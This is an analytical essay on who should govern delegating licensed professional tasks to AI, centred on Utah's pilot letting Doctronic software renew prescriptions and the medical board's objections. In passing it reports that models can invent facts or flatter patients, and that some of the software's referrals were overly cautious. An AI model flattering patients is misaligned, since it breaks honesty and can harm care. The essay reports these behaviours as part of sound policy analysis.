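# Who should decide which tasks are delegated to AI: professions or outside regulators

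## What is being decided, and who decides it now

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and many other workers need a state licence to work. In the United States, 21.6 per cent of employed people held one in 2025, including 71.3 per cent of health practitioners and technicians and 59.8 per cent of people in legal occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. These professions have long had a large say in who may do their work. AI systems can now do some of that work. Chatbots draft court filings for people without lawyers, and a pilot in Utah lets software renew prescriptions by itself. Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do a task that a licensed professional would otherwise do, whether or not a professional approves each result. Professional bodies, state agencies, technology companies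 and patient groups disagree about who should decide which tasks may be delegated.

### Three decisions

People arguing about delegation often conflate three decisions: whether the law should reserve a task for licence holders, whether a licence holder may delegate that task to AI, and whether a particular system is good enough to do it. Each decision requires a different kind of knowledge, and in the United States different bodies usually make them.

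Legal advice shows how reservation works. Anyone may explain in general terms how an eviction proceeds, but only a lawyer licensed by the state may apply the law to a particular tenant's situation. Anyone else who does so commits unlicensed practice. According to Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, courts mostly look at the service rather than its source, so advice on an individual's case can break the rule whether it comes from a person, a book or a chatbot. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has answered that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" and so cannot practise law. In medicine, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, also focuses on the service. It covers any software that performs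 patient-specific work for which a person would need a clinical licence.

Even where the law reserves a task for licensed professionals, a doctor or lawyer may still want to delegate it to a machine, and the rules then apply to the professional. Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, argues that the professional's own licence is enough for now if the professional supervises the system, though a licensed doctor who does not understand the software is not qualified to supervise it. The American Bar Association's model rules also call for independent professional judgement from lawyers, and some commentators doubt that a lawyer who simply adopts a program's answer is exercising any. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues more broadly that licensing law has no way to express what professionals vouch for when they sign work whose substance came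 from a model.

Haupt argues that once nobody supervises an AI system, the system itself should need a licence in advance. Such a licence would be a judgement about a particular product, and the closest equivalent for medical software is a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves drugs and medical devices. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and the agency had cleared no autonomous prescribing service when the paper was written. The FDA's methods suit a tool with one job, such as reading a CT scan. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) thinks they suit a general model badly, because the same model may interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients. He also does not accept a pass in a medical examination as proof of readiness,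 since a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts or flatter the patient in practice. Law has no counterpart to the FDA, though some scholars have proposed exempting legal chatbots from the unlicensed-practice rules if they pass a certification.

A state's decision to let AI do a task may not depend on how accurate the system is. A state may allow only people to renew prescriptions even if a system is accurate enough to do it, or it may allow renewals by software whose accuracy no independent body has measured. A bill now before Congress would link two of the decisions by letting an AI system count as a lawful prescriber where a state approves.

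Meanwhile AI companies make many of these choices by default. Escher and colleagues turned 65 court rulings on unlicensed legal practice into test conversations, ran them through 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026, and classed 58.4 per cent of the answers as legal advice of the kind that courts reserve to lawyers. The rate ran from 20.3 per cent for one of Meta's models to 88.5 per cent for one of DeepSeek's. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched the human annotators' labels less closely than those matched each other, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The trend over time is clearer. In its written principles of 2023, Anthropic told its model to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. The 2026 version compares the model to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. No court or bar authority took part in this change. The company's Claude Fable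 5 gave legal advice of this kind 35.6 percentage points more often than its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, though the two models differ in other ways too, so the change of policy may not account for the whole gap.

### Boards, associations and outside regulators

A licence is a government's permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. A certificate, which usually comes from a private body, is evidence of skill, but people without one can still do the job. Each licence has a scope of practice, the set of tasks its holder may legally perform. A nurse's scope is narrower than a doctor's, and much of professional politics consists of disputes over the boundary between them.

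Licensing boards grant and withdraw these licences. A professional association, such as the American Medical Association (AMA), represents a profession but does not issue licences. An outside regulator is a public body that members of the profession do not run, such as a product-safety agency like the FDA, a consumer agency or a state AI office.

In the United States, professions regulate themselves through licensing boards that are state agencies, not private clubs. The boards' rules can have the force of law, and anyone who works without the required licence may be prosecuted. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) reviewed the statutes of all fifty states and found 1,790 licensing boards. The law requires 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent, to have a majority of members who hold the licence and practise the occupation. About 78 per cent have explicit power to make rules. Allensworth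 thinks the count understates the professions' control because seats for members of the public often stand empty and some boards deny those members a vote. Her count also excludes state bar associations because no statute created them.

Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* calls this arrangement a "grand bargain", in which a profession gets freedom from interference in return for looking after public safety. The Supreme Court put a condition on that freedom in 2015, ruling in a case about North Carolina's dental board that a board controlled by active practitioners can be sued under competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

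Leaving a decision "to the profession" usually means leaving it with a state agency that practitioners control, so giving it "to the state" may only move it from one state agency to another. When Utah's medical board objected to the prescription pilot, it was opposing the state's own AI office.

### How medicine and law won these powers

For most of the nineteenth century, anyone in the United States could set up as a doctor. In *Tell Me Mohr*, an excerpt from a history of medical licensing, Mohr describes a market in which homoeopaths, herbalists, bonesetters and travelling "cancer doctors" competed with medical school graduates. By 1830 several states had let medical societies issue licences, but they did not punish practice without one, and fewer and fewer doctors bothered to pay for one. Physicians from the mainstream schools called themselves Regulars, and their leaders founded the AMA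 in 1847. They kept asking for a compulsory licence, and legislators kept refusing. Mohr thinks the refusal was reasonable because the Regulars could not show that their patients did better, and homoeopaths had the better record in the epidemics of the 1840s and 1850s.

West Virginia was the first state to pass and enforce a restrictive law, in the early 1880s, after a campaign by its Regulars. A doctor there had to hold a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, have practised continuously in the state for ten years before March 1881, or pass an examination by members of the State Board of Health. Practising without the board's certificate became a crime. A doctor named Dent had worked in Newburg only since 1876. His diploma came from a college of the Eclectics, who favoured herbal remedies and were rivals of the Regulars, and the board rejected it because it did not consider the college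 reputable. A court fined him 50 dollars. Dent appealed, arguing that the state had taken away his livelihood without due process of law.

Dent lost. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1889 ruling, *Dent v. West Virginia*, rests on an argument about information. Everyone may need a doctor, Justice Field wrote, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a doctor has, so patients must rely on a licence from an authority competent to judge. A state may set whatever qualifications it thinks necessary, so long as they relate to the profession and a person can meet them by reasonable study. It may add conditions as medical knowledge grows. *Dent* gave other states a model to copy, and it remains the clearest statement of why licences exist. But the argument only requires that the authority be competent, not that it consist of doctors. Dent's own case illustrates why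 somemight prefer an authority that doesn't, since his competitors had campaigned for the board that rejected his college.

Lawyers got their monopoly from judges. Rigertas (2009), in *Lobbying and Litigating Against "Legal Bootleggers"*, recounts how bar associations spent the 1920s asking legislatures to define the practice of law, with little success. Her later research, summarised by the Legal History Blog (2018), traces the movement back to Illinois and New York in the late 1800s. When the Depression cut lawyers' incomes, the associations turned to litigation. They filed hundreds of suits against non-lawyers and companies, arguing that only the courts had constitutional power to define the practice of law. Judges, who belonged to the same profession, mostly agreed. Engstrom and Stone, in *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis*, describe how about 1,100 automobile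 clubs gave their members free legal help with accidents and driving charges until the bar's suits ended this. As a result of the courts' control, legislatures could create nurse practitioners and physician's assistants, who train for less time than doctors and cost less, but in most states they still cannot create the equivalent in law.

Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, tested how far self-interest explained this licensing, using eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930. If licensing existed mainly to keep competitors out, it should have reduced entry without improving quality. They found that it restricted entry only for architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians. States with stricter medical licensing had lower infant, maternal and appendicitis mortality, the kinds of death where a doctor's skill mattered at the time, and their doctors earned no more than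 doctors elsewhere. Law and Kim conclude that the evidence for this period fits Justice Field's account better than the self-interest explanation, though they cannot rule out the latter.

### When a rule is too strict or too lax

Critics call the professions' rules too strict, too lax, or sometimes both, but these criticisms mean little without a measure. One useful measure compares the harm a rule prevents with the benefit it withholds. A rule is too strict if the benefit it withholds outweighs the harm it prevents, and too lax if a tighter rule would prevent more harm than it would cause.

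Suppose a state has 10,000 prescriptions to renew. If an AI system renews them alone, its mistakes harm 40 patients. If a doctor must review every renewal, mistakes harm only 15. But some patients run out of medicine while they wait for review, and this harms another 30. The review rule then raises the total harmed from 40 to 45. If doctors work faster and the delay harms only 10, the total falls to 25 and the rule is justified.

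| Invented example: 10,000 renewals | Harmed by mistakes | Harmed by delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Doctor reviews each one, long delay | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Doctor reviews each one, short delay | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Review spares 25 patients from mistakes, so the rule prevents more harm than it causes as long as delay harms fewer than 25. The AI system is the same in the last two rows, so its error rate alone is not enough to decide whether a doctor should have to sign.

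Harms are harder to compare in real cases because they differ in severity, and a patient injured by a wrong dose is easier to trace than one who went without treatment. AI also has to be compared with what people would otherwise get. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, and Escher and colleagues consider it unclear whether chatbots leave such people better off. The balance of harms will also differ between tasks within a single profession. When LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, 23.5 per cent supported letting AI refill low-risk drugs on its own for patients without complex conditions, but at most 5 per cent supported letting it issue new prescriptions. The survey measured opinion rather than harm, but it shows that even the people whose work is at stake do not treat prescribing as one task.

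### Where the positions part

Nearly everyone in the dispute says that patients and clients come first. They part on facts, and on whom to trust with the sums.

People disagree about whether professions reserve too many tasks for their own members, so that people go without help a machine could safely give. They also disagree about a separate question, whether the same professions enforce safety too loosely. Both criticisms could be true, since a medical board might block safe software while still letting careless doctors practice.

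Critics of professional boards fear that the boards will use safety rules to keep competitors out and incomes up, while critics of outside regulators fear that those regulators will end up serving the technology companies.

Professions and outside regulators also differ in expertise. Haupt complains that the debate prizes expertise in AI and neglects expertise in the fields where people use it, and she would build on the states' existing regulation of professionals. Bressman wants a central authority with common standards, because fifty improvised sets would repeat the disorder of early medicine. Legal authority is also divided, and not according to who has the expertise. A medical board can revoke a doctor's licence, but software companies hold no licence for it to revoke. The FDA can keep a device off the market but cannot decide who may practise medicine.

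Finally, they disagree about whether one body should make all three decisions. An expert at Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that a federal office certify that a system is competent, while states decide its scope of practice and supervision.

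## Utah's medical board against the state's AI office

Utah's medical licensing board and the state's AI office have spent much of 2026 arguing about whether software may renew prescriptions without a doctor. Both are part of the Department of Commerce. The contract, the letters and the board's minutes are public, so readers can check each side's claims.

### The power to waive rules

Utah's legislature passed SB 149 in 2024. The law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and gave it a regulatory sandbox to run, meaning a programme that waives named rules for a company for a limited time while the state monitors the results. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the procedure. A company in any industry submits a plan for deployment and safety, and the office vets it. If the office agrees, the company operates under monitoring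 for a pilot period, and the office reports its findings to the legislature. (Utah has a separate sandbox for legal services.)

Utah's AI office has broad power to waive rules. Its director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the office accepts products with no "good regulatory pathway", including some that break current law. In those cases, the company argues that legislators probably did not mean to block such a product.

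Doctronic, which offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, applied to renew prescriptions. It signed a contract on 23 and 24 October 2025 with the AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing, the agency that enforces Utah's licensing laws. The medical board was not a party to the contract. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the deal on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

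The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the software authorise renewals for Utah residents. The division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice, and not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the software approved. The contract also exempts the software from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Patients who are harmed can still sue. Federal law still applies, though the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

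The contract also states that it does not endorse the technology. Utah has therefore opened a reserved task to software that no one has yet certified as good enough, and the pilot is meant to test whether it is.

### How the software renews a prescription

A patient opens a free account, verifies their identity through an outside company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks the name, and queries Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

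Otherwise the software asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests the drug requires. It then applies clinical guidelines and, if a renewal looks appropriate, sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as the work of an AI system. It passes complicated or doubtful cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, but the doctor who answers a pharmacist works with Doctronic. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price of a renewal as 4 dollars.

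The software may renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs listed in the contract, which include contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

Doctors' review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
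| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The contract lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Later accounts of the phases differ from the signed text. According to Dinsmore, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 per cent after that. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10 per cent sample. Both accounts omit the contract's full review of the next 1,000 patients. The contract allows written amendments, so the terms may have changed.

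Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of the visits, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2 per cent. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study. It also provides little evidence about prescription renewals, because diagnosing an urgent complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug.

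### The letter and the reply

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the medical board's fourteen members wrote to the AI office (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had heard of the agreement only once the system was live, and strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and new interactions, and that without this a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

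Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who directs the licensing division, answered the next day. They refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that it already met the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a competent practitioner, because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. They also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, they added that a board may issue such a letter only from a public meeting.

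Boyd and Steinagel did not deny that the state had left the board out before launch. More than ten weeks passed between the signing of the contract and the announcement, and the contract promises the board the benchmarking results, so the parties had at least planned to share those with it. But the board's letter does not mention that Boyd had discussed the pilot with the board on 19 March, a month before the letter. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day list only six members as present, four of whom later signed the letter. The list may be incomplete, since the same minutes credit a motion to a member marked absent.

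The board's complaint about medical review is weaker. Its members wrote that people with medical backgrounds must review every proposal before it starts, and implied that this had not happened. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) that several Utah-licensed doctors or pharmacists had examined the drug list and had several drugs removed before launch. It did not name these reviewers, who left flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, on the list. The office proposed removing flecainide only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised the choice of drugs. This is fairly good evidence that the state would have benefited from asking the boards first.

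On supervision, the board and the state were discussing different phases of the same plan. The board objected to renewals without a doctor's judgement, which phase three permits for most patients. The state defended phase one, in which a doctor signs every renewal. Evidence that phase one is safe would not show that phase three is, and the board did not mention phase one in its letter.

The board also offered no evidence of a financial motive. Boyd and Steinagel replied that the department promotes no private company and has no interest in any company's financial results. The first claim is hard to accept, because the January announcement advertised a "groundbreaking partnership" and included a statement from Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, that he hoped other states would follow Utah. The state had publicly committed itself to the pilot's success, even if it had no money at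 stake.

The board soon resolved the procedural objection. On 21 May it met in public, heard a state lawyer explain the open-meetings law, and ratified its letter. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the vote as unanimous. The letter's eleven signers were eight doctors and three physician assistants. The three members who had not signed were a doctor and the board's only two public members. The minutes list both public members as present and note that they explained why they had not signed, but do not give their reasons. A critic of professional boards could still take the split over signing as a sign of self-interest.

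The state was right about the board's legal position. Many American boards can make binding rules, but in Utah the division administers the licensing laws and the board advises it. The AI office had the power to launch the pilot without the board's consent, but Boyd and Steinagel partly conceded that it should not have done so when they promised to involve the board more in vetting future pilots.

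### Who else took sides

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, backed the call for suspension. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent on 13 May, concentrated on the later phases and warned that review by doctors would become occasional instead of continuous. On 30 July, Public Citizen published a letter from eleven organisations, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). They asked the federation, which represents the country's medical boards, to press those boards to oppose AI renewals until the legality and safety of the renewals had been reviewed.

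In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, and its Utah chapter wrote to the board to express concern about the pilot. They urged the board to seek strong safeguards and preserve doctors' oversight. The American Medical Association has also warned against AI prescribing, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

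Axios also reported that a group of security researchers had found flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot and said the flaws persisted after they alerted the company. The Utah pilot has some safeguards of its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges on its public page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack. The office judged that the pilot's guardrails make harm to ordinary users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the release of controlled drugs. The testers' finding is more relevant to people who try to trick the software than to the patients the board was worried about.

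### What the state changed

The May memorandum made some concessions to the critics. Besides dropping flecainide, the office proposed that the software screen patients for signs of bleeding before every renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. The office also wanted the software barred from renewing short courses of steroids by itself and wanted scheduled doctor visits for several higher-risk drugs.

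The office had also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The contract had preserved patients' right to sue, but under these terms they might have recovered little. Four months after launch, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

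A harder issue was whether the software should have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but a full record may also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The office considered requiring access to the record but decided against it. Doctronic would instead recommend that patients share their records or book a free video appointment, and would note the reason if they declined. The office feared that a strict rule would shut out people with no primary care provider, who make up 22.1 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate it cited.

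The office also argued that ordinary practice falls well short of the reassessment the board described. Clinicians covering for colleagues often approve queued refills with little individual review, although the office admitted that national data on this are limited. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval. These comparisons weaken the board's claim that every refill now gets a proper assessment, but the office conceded that they do not fully justify the pilot. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and a full record is most useful for long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

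One argument in the office's memorandum is inconsistent with the drug list. The office argued that requiring a record would add little safety because the list already left out the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included certain blood thinners, and the office called for current laboratory results before the software renews them. It also included chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug for which the office wanted a blood test on file, as well as metformin and statins, which the office gave as examples of drugs for which laboratory results are relevant.

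The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the AI office prepared for the board, reports that one drug had been removed from the list, the liability terms had changed and the medical records requirements had improved.

### How often the doctors agreed

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's summary, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time.

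The software referred the other 28 per cent of requests to a doctor. Doctors thought 69 per cent of its clinical referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

The 97 per cent figure makes the software look better than it should, because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could only turn disagreements into agreements. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had collected. They could not easily notice a question it had failed to ask or a detail the patient had left out. Alan Smith, the board's chair, raised this concern in May.

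Even taken at face value, the results show why the later phases are contentious. Of every 1,000 renewals the software recommended, about 30 would have had neither doctor's endorsement. A doctor checking a tenth of all renewals would see about three of those. The first doctor had usually asked for more information, so a missing endorsement does not imply that a patient was harmed, and the office's page on the pilot rates the reported disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents when it posted that update, about three months after launch.

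The AI office told the board in its slides that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and it presented the software's excess caution as a good sign. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the early agreement rates will come from a stricter system than the one patients use.

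The state also lacks figures for the harm that delay causes. Its memorandum cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who cannot afford the drug. Neither figure is an estimate of how many deaths or illnesses this software would prevent. The office says on its own page that it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

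In August, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state had begun an independent review of the results. Few people can have used the service if phase one still covers only 250 patients, but the number could be much larger if it covers 250 renewals in each drug class, as Dinsmore reports. The contract's twelve months began when it was signed, so the waiver was due to expire on 24 October 2026. The contract allows the office to extend the waiver once, by up to a year.

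### The working group and the acne pilot

The board held a special meeting on AI on 18 June. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards told members that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and does not cover autonomous use. The Utah Medical Association's representative said that AI should not replace care. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had started from "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this".

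Smith asked whether the board had the authority to propose a working group with the AI office. By August one existed, according to Boyd, and the office had also asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. The board now had a regular way to give the office its views, but Boyd did not mention any power to block a pilot.

Meanwhile, the programme grew. In March, before the board's letter, the state had given Legion Health a waiver to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, including common antidepressants. In October, the state launched a new round of pilots, ranging from prescription renewals to physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on by 9 October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*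 (Bruce, 2026).

In April, Boyd and Steinagel had reassured the board that Doctronic's software was strictly prohibited from starting new prescriptions. The October pilot run by Nolla Health allows software to issue a patient's first prescription for an acne treatment. The one-year pilot covers only treatments that go on the skin, which limits the possible harm, according to Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. But new prescriptions were what the prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues were least willing to leave to AI. The service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors, according to Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

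The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, has stronger liability terms than Doctronic's had. Nolla may not disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the software's output, a ban that would have ruled out Doctronic's malpractice waiver. Nolla must also show the office its terms of service before launch. The contract provides for outside auditors, vetted by the office, to check the results using data that do not identify patients. However, its clause preserving the right to sue is narrower than Doctronic's, because it refers to people who are "physically harmed" rather than to people who are harmed.

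Nolla's contract names the licensing division as the body the AI office consulted, and its general terms do not mention the medical board. The board may have seen the proposal through the working group, so the omission does not prove that the office bypassed it again. But the contract gives the board no formal role in approving or changing the pilot, even though the software now decides whether a patient should start a drug.

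## The case for leaving the decision to the professions

Utah's medical board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every AI pilot before it starts. Decades ago, economists and sociologists made most of the general case for giving professions that power when they tried to explain why societies let doctors and lawyers control their own work.

### Clients cannot judge the work

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked why medicine does not behave like an ordinary market. Unlike someone buying bread, a patient cannot try out an operation beforehand, and often cannot tell afterwards whether the surgeon or luck was responsible for the recovery. Justice Field had made a similar point in *Dent*. Arrow added that doctors earn money from the treatment, so patients need some assurance of good motives as well as competence. He thought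 this need explained strict entry rules better than doctors' wish for higher incomes did. He also mentioned state certification as a milder option than licensing, and argued that the choice depends on how hard it is for buyers to judge for themselves and how serious a mistake would be.

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) models how a market can lose its best practitioners when clients cannot tell good from bad. Suppose five advisers give advice worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 dollars, and each could earn 70 per cent of what their advice is worth in another job. Clients know only the average value of the advice, so they pay every adviser that amount.

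| Invented example | Worth of each remaining adviser's advice | Price | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard, at first | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The 100-dollar adviser, who could earn 70 elsewhere |
| Next | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | The 80-dollar adviser, who could earn 56 |
| Next | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The 60-dollar adviser, who could earn 42 |
| In the end | 20, 40 | 30 | Nobody |
| Minimum standard of 60 | 60, 80, 100 | 80 | Nobody |

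The best adviser leaves first because clients can't recognise her, though they would gladly pay the 70 dollars she needs if they could. Her departure lowers the average value of the advice on offer, which drives out the next best adviser, and so on until only the two worst remain. If the state bans anyone whose advice is worth less than 60 dollars, the three best stay, but a client with only 30 dollars to spend gets no advice. Leland found that a minimum standard does the most good where clients care a lot about quality and place little value on poor service.

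Leland's model supports having a standard, whoever sets it. He warned that a profession might set its own standard too high or too low, and he thought too high was more likely because existing members gain when fewer people compete with them.

Clients have the same difficulty with AI, since a tenant can judge a chatbot's legal advice no better than a lawyer's. Software is easier to check than a surgeon in one respect, because a tester can run the same system through thousands of cases before any client relies on it. But the tester has to know which answers are right. Doctronic's own evidence came largely from comparisons with doctors' decisions.

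### Knowing which tasks are routine

In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), the sociologist Eliot Freidson compared three ways of controlling work. Customers can control it through what they buy, managers through rules and orders, or workers through their own training and standards. Freidson defended control by workers in jobs that depend on judgement in individual cases, because neither customers nor managers can specify good work in advance.

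A task may look routine to an outsider who does not know the exceptions. *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports a story that Avani Patel, a doctor from Mississippi, told at the American Medical Association's annual meeting in June. An AI program had diagnosed a patient with diabetes after reading 11.2 as the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. An HbA1c of 11.2 would mean badly controlled diabetes, but the number was the patient's level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and it was only a little low. Patel heard the story from another delegate, and one anecdote cannot show how common such mistakes are. But anyone who reads blood tests for a living would know to check which test the number came from.

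In *Professional Speech* (2016), Haupt describes professions as "knowledge communities" whose members share a training and a way of telling sound claims from unsound ones, and who keep revising what they accept. A doctor's advice is good if it falls within the range that the profession would defend. In malpractice suits, courts already usually rely on other practitioners to explain the standard of care, because no statute lists the right treatment for every patient. If courts use the profession's knowledge to judge whether a doctor treated a patient properly, whoever decides whether software could have done so should draw on that knowledge too.

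*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints a passage of AMA policy that calls medical specialty societies, clinical experts and informaticists (specialists in health data) "best positioned" to identify the right uses of AI in their fields. The policy also says they should set the standards.

Freidson would have been wary of taking this on trust, because he argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that autonomy had made doctors insular and led them to overestimate their own knowledge. A profession that knows why a task used to need judgement may also be slow to accept that the task no longer does.

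### A person who can lose a licence

A doctor or psychologist is an identifiable person who owes duties to the client and can lose their livelihood. If something goes wrong, a licensing board can ask them to explain the decision and stop them from treating anyone else. A patient can sue a software company, but only after being harmed, and only if they notice the harm and can pay a lawyer or find one who will work for a share of the damages.

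For *AI in Psychology Regulation Across Six U.S. and Canadian Boards*, the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards collected views from regulators in Arizona, Minnesota, Missouri, New Mexico, Ontario and Quebec. All six agreed that psychologists remain accountable when they use AI. Tony DeBono, who heads Ontario's regulator, rejected the excuse "it was AI that did it". Meranda Marrin, a member of New Mexico's board, said the board would want to know whether the psychologist understood the tool's limitations and reviewed the output properly. Quebec's regulator would also look at whether the client gave informed consent and whether the tool was valid and reliable.

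Utah's contract with Doctronic weakens this kind of accountability, because under it doctors cannot be disciplined merely for being the named prescriber. In the last phase, most renewals would go out under the name of a doctor who had not looked at them and whose licence was not at stake. The argument for professional control is strong here, provided boards use their powers.

### Guidance can change faster than law

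A legislature may take years to amend a licensing statute, and the Texas legislature holds a regular session only every other year. A professional body can issue new guidance whenever its members or trustees agree on it. The AMA adopted policies on AI in 2018 and 2019, and its trustees approved new principles in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Between June and November 2026, it produced a resolution, three frameworks and a policy on licensing.

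Professional bodies can also be slow. MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns* describes an annual meeting where delegates debated a report and two resolutions on AI, couldn't agree, and postponed the decision until November. One resolution dealt with whether to call the technology "augmented intelligence". Utah's legislature created its sandbox in 2024, the same year that the Federation of State Medical Boards issued guidance that did not cover AI acting without a doctor.

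Associations can also move quickly because their guidance is not binding. It gains legal force only if a board adopts it, a legislature copies it or a court accepts it as evidence of the standard of care. This makes speed the weakest of the four arguments.

### What the AMA wants

The AMA's June resolution began with the Texas Medical Association. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the association adopted a policy against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool and asked its delegates to propose something similar nationally. The AMA agreed to lobby for laws that would require AI tools to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy. Such a law would permit the first phase of Utah's pilot, in which a doctor approves each renewal, but probably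 not the last phase.

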